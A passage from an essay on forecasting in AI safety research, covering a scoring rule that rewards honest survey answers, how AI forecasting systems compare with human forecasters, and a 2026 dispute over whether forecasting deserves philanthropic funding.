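using the geometric mean for the average. Suppose 40% of researchers choose interpretability as the best agenda when people had predicted 30%, and 20% choose control when people had also predicted 30%. Those who chose interpretability earn 0.29 and those who chose control lose 0.41. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

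This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who prefers control will usually expect it to be more popular than other people realise, so they will see "control" as the answer most likely to beat its predicted share. The theory assumes a large group whose members start from similar assumptions and don't coordinate, so it suits a survey of 200 people better than a panel of five. The method also rewards honest answers even when the whole field is wrong. For an anonymous survey where nobody gains from lying, the extra complication probably isn't worth it.

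### AI forecasters

AI systems could forecast any question at very little cost. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from summer 2026, tried one from FutureSearch, the company that automated question writing. The system took five minutes and $8 of credits to estimate a 7% chance that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040, and it cited 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%.

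AI systems have a strong record on short-term questions. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Partway through the summer contest, the same system was around 40th, so a single ranking involves a lot of luck. Two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, as were two of the AI systems. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the best people and the best systems are too close to separate clearly, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

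Unlike questions about elections, questions about convergence run for years, and few similar ones have ever resolved. When the two systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%, the blogger, who supports the idea, didn't accept the numbers and guessed that the systems aren't good at such questions. That may be motivated reasoning, as the blogger partly admits, but there is little evidence for or against the guess.

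If an AI forecaster does well partly because it can look up a market price or a crowd's forecast, it will be much less useful on a question that has neither. *Ben Stewart's Quick takes* raises this problem, which matters even more for questions with few forecasters. A fair test would hide both from the AI. Copies of one model also make correlated errors, so a hundred runs aren't independent forecasts, and even rival companies' models learned from much the same text.

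For now, AI forecasters are probably best used before and alongside human ones. At $8 each, forecasts on 75 candidate questions would cost $600 and would show which ones have obvious answers. A sponsor could also open a market at the AI's probability. Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor's expected loss depends on how far the final price is from the opening one, so a good opening forecast saves money. Human traders then earn most where they have information missing from the AI's forecast. The sponsor's maximum loss rises, though, as in the example that opened at 13%.

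### The dispute over funding

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post by a trader once ranked first on Manifold, argues that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible results. According to the post, other causes have saved lives or got hens out of cages, while forecasting has mostly produced platforms and tools and survives because people enjoy it and it feels productive. If forecasts were really useful, the post argues, funders would be hiring forecasting teams or subsidising markets on important questions. Markets on research agendas do badly by that standard, since hardly anyone has paid for forecasts on them.

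Rosenberg replied that forecasts had informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one public example, forecasters in a tournament predicted that AI systems would soon saturate most existing benchmarks, and the tournament partly inspired Coefficient Giving's call for better ones. Rosenberg thinks a fairer comparison is with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to trace. The critic answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. That warning is fair, but it doesn't show that Rosenberg is wrong.

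Some of the numbers are also disputed. In the comments on the post, the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, denied having received millions in funding, and the critic promised a correction. Another commenter guessed that forecasting received about $10 million a year of AI-related philanthropy, even on a generous definition, and thought that amount seemed reasonable.

Coefficient Giving had planned $8–10 million in grants for AI forecasting and reasoning tools, but warned in a February 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals* that it would fund fewer projects than announced. It closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. This leaves one fewer obvious source of money for a large panel on AI safety methods.

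A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which has itself funded forecasting, made the most useful contribution for questions about convergence. The superforecaster doubted that any important institution would act differently on 63% than on 65%. But when they investigated a grant to a security think tank, almost everyone they interviewed regarded good forecasts as a side effect and the work of producing them as the main benefit, such as writing useful questions and finding out exactly where people disagree.

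Five researchers who try to agree on what would count as a shared evaluation will learn something about their field even if only ten people ever forecast the question. The case for paying 35 forecasters depends instead on whether anyone would use their forecast. A funder can check this by writing down what it would do if the forecast were 20% and what it would do if it were 60%. If the two plans are the same, it should spend the money on something else.
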